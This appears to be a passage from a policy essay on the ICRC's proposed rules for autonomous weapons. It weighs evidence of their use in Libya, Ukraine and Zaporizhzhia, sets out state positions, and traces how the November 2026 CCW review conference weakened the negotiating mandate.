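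The ICRC prefers to compare people who use autonomous weapons with people who use other weapons. This comparison is useful here because the closest alternative to an autonomous drone that targets soldiers is often the same drone with a pilot. The pilot watches through the drone's camera and is safer than an infantryman under fire, so he has less reason to shoot out of fear, although Heller quotes drone pilots who had come to treat killing casually.

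The ICRC also notes that limits on autonomous weapons would not stop armed forces from using new technology to improve precision. An army could equip a piloted drone with software that recognises raised hands and can block a shot. Heller's case would then have to rest on the benefit of removing the pilot, not just on better software. Removing the pilot might help if pilots are exhausted or vengeful.

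### Precedents for protecting people more than objects

International law already bans some weapons for use against people while allowing similar ones against objects. The ICRC gives these examples, among others:

| Banned for use against people | Still allowed against objects |
|---|---|
| Bullets that explode inside the human body | Explosive armour-piercing ammunition |
| Lasers designed to cause permanent blindness | Anti-materiel lasers |
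| Anti-personnel mines | Anti-vehicle mines |

These precedents show that a line between people and objects can work in a treaty, but the reasons for drawing it differ. States banned exploding bullets and blinding lasers because of the injuries they cause. That reason may not apply to an autonomous drone, which may carry the same explosive as a piloted one and cause the same wounds.

Mines are the closest precedent because the victim triggers the weapon and the user does not know who that will be. States first tried to make mines safer through a 1980 protocol that restricted their use and a 1996 amendment that added rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines could stay active. Most states then decided these rules were not enough for anti-personnel mines and agreed to ban them in 1997. This is a reason to doubt that similar rules would be enough for autonomous weapons that target people.

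However, a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child and may remain dangerous for years. A drone might be able to distinguish them, and a small one would run out of power quickly. The comparison is therefore strongest for simple weapons that fire at any human shape or source of body heat, and weaker for those with good recognition software.

The ICRC also argues that bans work best when states agree on them before armies field the weapon, as with exploding bullets and blinding lasers, because no army then has to give up a weapon it already relies on. Whether there is still time for such a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons depends on how far armies have already gone toward fielding them.

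### Evidence of use against people

In May 2021, the ICRC said it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from mines. A UN panel of experts had recently reported that during fighting in Libya in March 2020, unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down logistics convoys and retreating forces. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* reproduces the passage.

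The passage describes what the Kargu-2, a small armed drone, could do, but it does not establish that one selected and struck a person by itself. The word "or" leaves open which weapons carried out the attacks, and the passage identifies no one killed by a Kargu-2. It therefore does not disprove the ICRC's statement. Heller's remark that armed forces have used weapons "with a fully autonomous mode" in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh does not disprove it either, because a human operator may still have chosen the targets.

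A more direct claim emerged in June 2026. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a single test of fully autonomous quadcopters. The drones flew to the front line and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which software was to find and attack any target in a set area. Piloted drones sent to inspect the results found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers. Tyson's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) dates the test to 2024, and ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) places it near Bakhmut.

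If this account is accurate, the drones did what the ICRC wants to prohibit. But the account comes from a manufacturer, and the conclusion that the autonomous drones killed the soldiers is based on finding their bodies afterwards. Kokhanovskyi also said that the technology never went into wider use, according to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026). A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems and that people always made the key decisions.

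More physical evidence exists about a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, describes it as fully autonomous. But The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), based on reporting by the *New York Times*, states that operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station and its software chose a target in the last part of the flight. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before it reached its target.

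Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage said the software was trained to recognise propane tanks. Investigators had also found small Nvidia computers in other Russian drones that lacked antennas for remote control, and data showing which types of object the software would attack. This is stronger evidence of autonomous targeting than the panel's report on Libya provides, but it concerns a weapon aimed at objects rather than people.

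The ban on anti-personnel weapons would therefore not have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone, even though it killed three people. The ICRC's proposed limits on other autonomous weapons would have ruled out the attack, because a petrol station's propane tanks are not military objectives by nature and civilians were present.

Public evidence still does not show that any armed force routinely uses autonomous weapons against people, apart from mines. In October 2025 the ICRC wrote that a ban would be most effective if states agreed on it before anyone developed such weapons. If Kokhanovskyi's account is true, however, a Ukrainian company had already built one and tested it on soldiers in 2024.

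## How states and critics responded

By the time of that reported test, states had been discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW for ten years without agreeing on any binding rule. They disagreed about whether existing law was enough, what new rules should contain, and whether a body that needs every member's consent could produce them.

### Whether existing law is enough

The ICRC accepts that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, but it wants new rules partly because governments interpret that law differently. According to the UN and ICRC's *Joint call by the UN Secretary General and the President*, issued in October 2023, states without a specific agreement "can hold different views about how these general rules apply". They disagree, for example, about when an attack begins, and therefore about when users must complete their legal assessments.

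The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, published in June 2026, adds the practical argument that developers who know the new rules in advance can avoid costly redesigns. New rules would also answer the ethical objection, which existing law does not address directly.

Several military powers consider existing law and national reviews of new weapons sufficient. In a March 2018 working paper, the United States argued that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties, for example through munitions that deactivate themselves. Russia argued in a March 2019 paper that states could address the concerns by faithfully applying existing law. The British government took a similar view in its February 2024 reply to a House of Lords committee.

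These positions had changed little by autumn 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* reporting, states that the United States largely wanted to leave controls to individual governments. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for negotiating binding rules.

In April 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its working paper of July 2022 called a weapon unacceptable if it was lethal, needed no human intervention at any stage, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately and could evolve by learning. A drone that its operators could switch off would not meet that description, so China could support a ban on weapons that do without giving up much.

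National weapons reviews are useful, but they cannot settle disagreements about the law, because each government's lawyers apply that government's reading of it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires these reviews, also binds only the Protocol's parties. The United States, India and Israel are not parties, although the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. A treaty on autonomous weapons would give governments a rule written for these weapons, though they could still disagree about phrases such as the ICRC's "to the maximum extent feasible".

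The ICRC's answer to the claim that autonomy could spare civilians is weaker. In a June 2026 paper, it points out that promoters often promise more precise and humane weapons, yet the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have brought widespread devastation. This is a reason to distrust such promises, but it does not show that autonomy caused the harm.

Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer who runs the Lawfire blog at Duke University, opposes rules written for a single technology. He argues that engineers may have solved the original problem by the time states agree, and that the rules may then block weapons that protect civilians better. He adds that soldiers might lose respect for the law as a whole if it banned such weapons. He thinks special rules are unnecessary if an autonomous weapon is likely to comply with the core principles at least as well as the alternatives.

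Dunlap's objection applies to some of the ICRC's proposals more than others. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons by what they do, so new software would not make the definition obsolete. A rule that users must be able to foresee a weapon's effects becomes easier to meet as weapons improve. The objection applies more to the ban on targeting people, which would stay in force even if machines became very good at recognising surrender. The ICRC partly intends this, because its ethical objection does not depend on accuracy. States that accept only the legal argument have more reason to want a provision for reviewing the ban later.

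### What the rules should contain

In 2021 the campaign group Article 36 noted that the French defence ministry's ethics committee had arrived at a structure similar to the ICRC's combination of bans and restrictions, though in different terms. Article 36 hoped this structure would stop governments talking past one another.

Support for the approach grew over the next two years. In October 2022, 70 states called for internationally agreed rules and limits in a statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In February 2023, the ICRC reported, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states meeting in Costa Rica called for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. Later that year, Argentina and a group of other states submitted a draft CCW protocol built around meaningful human control.

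Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States had offered a different text in March 2022. Their nonbinding paper listed principles and good practices, most of which restated existing law. It ruled out inherently indiscriminate weapons but not weapons that target soldiers. Governments could therefore agree that some autonomous weapons were unacceptable and still disagree about whether a treaty should ban anything that was not already illegal.

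The same disagreement shaped the text that the Group of Governmental Experts produced between 2024 and 2026. In 2023 the CCW's members had asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the experts could write rules without deciding whether the rules would bind anyone. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) assessed their draft in August 2026:

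| Subject | ICRC's proposal | Experts' draft, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban at every stage from development to use | Ban on use where users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires |
| Weapons that target people | Ban | No ban |
| Other targets | Only military objectives by nature | No such limit, though drafts of May and December 2025 had one |
| Human control | Supervision and the ability to intervene | Human judgement and control, with specific measures |

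The draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and called for testing in realistic and varied conditions. Its ban on unpredictable effects was narrower than the ICRC's because it covered only use. An army could therefore stockpile a weapon and decide before each mission whether it could foresee the effects. This is close to Wood's view that lawfulness depends on the particular mission.

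The ICRC nevertheless called the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. It asked states to keep the existing provisions and add two more, one banning autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of people and the other restricting targets to objects that are military objectives by nature. Without these additions, it argued, the text would only restate humanitarian law.

The ICRC also supported its proposed ban on targeting people by raising a concern about policing. Governments that acquired such weapons for war might use them against their own populations, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also obtain them. Because these arguments are about who ends up with the weapons, they would apply even if the weapons worked perfectly on a battlefield.

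Both insertions needed the consent of every state in the group, including Russia and the United States. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), calls it a significant diplomatic breakthrough because the group drew up a set of elements by consensus. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), finds that the report understates the progress states had made but is enough to begin negotiations.

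The final definition covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without an operator's intervention. Unlike the ICRC's definition, it seems to leave out systems that can only injure people or destroy uncrewed equipment.

In another respect, the final text may be too broad. It requires only that the components operate together, whereas earlier drafts required them to be "functionally integrated". Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would have fallen outside the earlier wording. The group's chair said that the new phrase meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. He warns that in a network where different sensors and computers can each contribute to a strike, equipment that is not a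 weapon could count as part of a weapon and require a legal review.

### Where to make the rules

An older dispute concerns what states should do when they cannot agree within the CCW. In May 2021 Brian Cox, a former US Army lawyer then teaching at Cornell Law School, published *In Backing Future Autonomous Weapons Ban, the ICRC Appears Intent on Repeating Past Mistakes*, which accused the ICRC of preparing to bypass the CCW. Cox compared the ICRC's announcement with the campaigns against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In both cases CCW talks stalled, campaigners appealed to the public, and willing states wrote a treaty outside the CCW.

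When Cox wrote, the 1997 mine treaty had 164 parties and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions had 110. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and China, Russia and the United States have joined neither. Cox argued that the two bans had not become customary law, because state practice was not uniform enough. He concluded that only consensus in the CCW, among the states that do the fighting, was likely to produce meaningful limits.

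Cox is right that a treaty binds only the states that join it, but it can achieve a good deal without outlawing a weapon everywhere. Parties to the mine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. More recent events support Cox's argument. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the treaty because they feared an attack by neighbouring Russia, which had never joined it.

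He is less convincing when he treats the lack of consensus as a sign that a ban "is currently not warranted", because a single government can prevent consensus whatever the merits of the proposal. He also complains that the ICRC once described proportionality as a limit on the harm an attack causes, when the rule concerns the harm an attacker expects. That criticism doesn't affect the ICRC's case on autonomous weapons, which depends on what users can foresee.

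The ICRC's June 2026 paper cites the treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons, mines and cluster munitions as successes. It also cites the ban on blinding lasers, but states adopted that ban by consensus in the CCW in 1995, so that example supports Cox's preference for the CCW as much as the ICRC's argument for acting early. Armies also had less to lose by giving up blinding lasers than they would by giving up autonomous drones.

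The ICRC's 2021 position supported work in the CCW, and five years later the ICRC was still asking for a new CCW protocol, although Cox had predicted that it would abandon the CCW. It also applied wider political pressure. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to negotiate a binding instrument and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026", as Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported.

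Negotiations had not started when the leaders of the UN and the ICRC repeated their appeal on 25 August 2026, and they now asked for talks to begin at once. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Guterres's warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which he meant machines targeting humans autonomously.

The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted for action every year. Its resolutions do not bind states, but the votes in its First Committee show how governments lined up:

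| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the CCW experts' text, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations in the CCW |

The vote totals changed little, but some important states changed their votes. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and Israel abstained, while India voted against it and argued for keeping the subject in the CCW. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents on 29 October 2026 as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

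The 163 votes in favour overstate support for a treaty, because the resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be voluntary. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that have supported a legally binding instrument in general, and 76 that are willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Of those 76, 70 are parties to the CCW. They make up a majority of its 128 parties, but the CCW decides by consensus.

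### The November 2026 review conference

The experts' mandate ended in 2026, so the CCW's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November had to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days a year in 2027 and 2028.

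Schialer's proposal began the week with majority support. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates then weakened it. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account is the most detailed:

1. By Thursday evening, delegates had put forward "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
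2. On Friday afternoon a new text proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
3. During the night, the protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol". Delegates then removed the presumption.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".
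5. By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference adopted this last version. States must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but they have not decided whether it will be binding. Any party can veto the result. The mandate does not commit states to the structure of bans and restrictions that the ICRC has promoted since 2021.

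Russia resisted most strongly. It blocked the agenda on the opening day, and its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising the *Guardian*, reports that diplomats accused Russia of filibustering but thought the United States was looking for a statement everyone could accept. The United States still opposed a binding treaty and proposed taking five years to settle a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on earlier disarmament treaties, said states could negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months.

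Opposition to a treaty did not follow the usual alliances. According to Bot Mutiny, China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one, while Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. Bot Mutiny also puts France and Germany in the second group, but they had joined 50 states on 22 October in calling for a strict negotiating mandate. They may have wanted negotiations without committing to a binding result.

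Reactions depended on what people had hoped for. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward". In NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, describes a "significant achievement" but concedes that it could be viewed less favourably. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Three days later, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon or method of war should take the fighting out of human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

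The mandate is a small advance on the previous one because its goal is an instrument, not only the elements of one. But the CCW has not adopted a protocol since 2003, and the governments that weakened the mandate can also weaken the instrument.

Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty will have to negotiate it outside the CCW. Such a treaty could include the ICRC's ban on targeting people, because opponents could not block the ban, and states that are not CCW members could help write the treaty. In Geneva, Egypt's delegates shouted at the chair after the conference excluded several non-member states from the negotiations. But Russia and the United States would probably stay out of a treaty made outside the CCW, as they did with the treaties on mines and cluster munitions.
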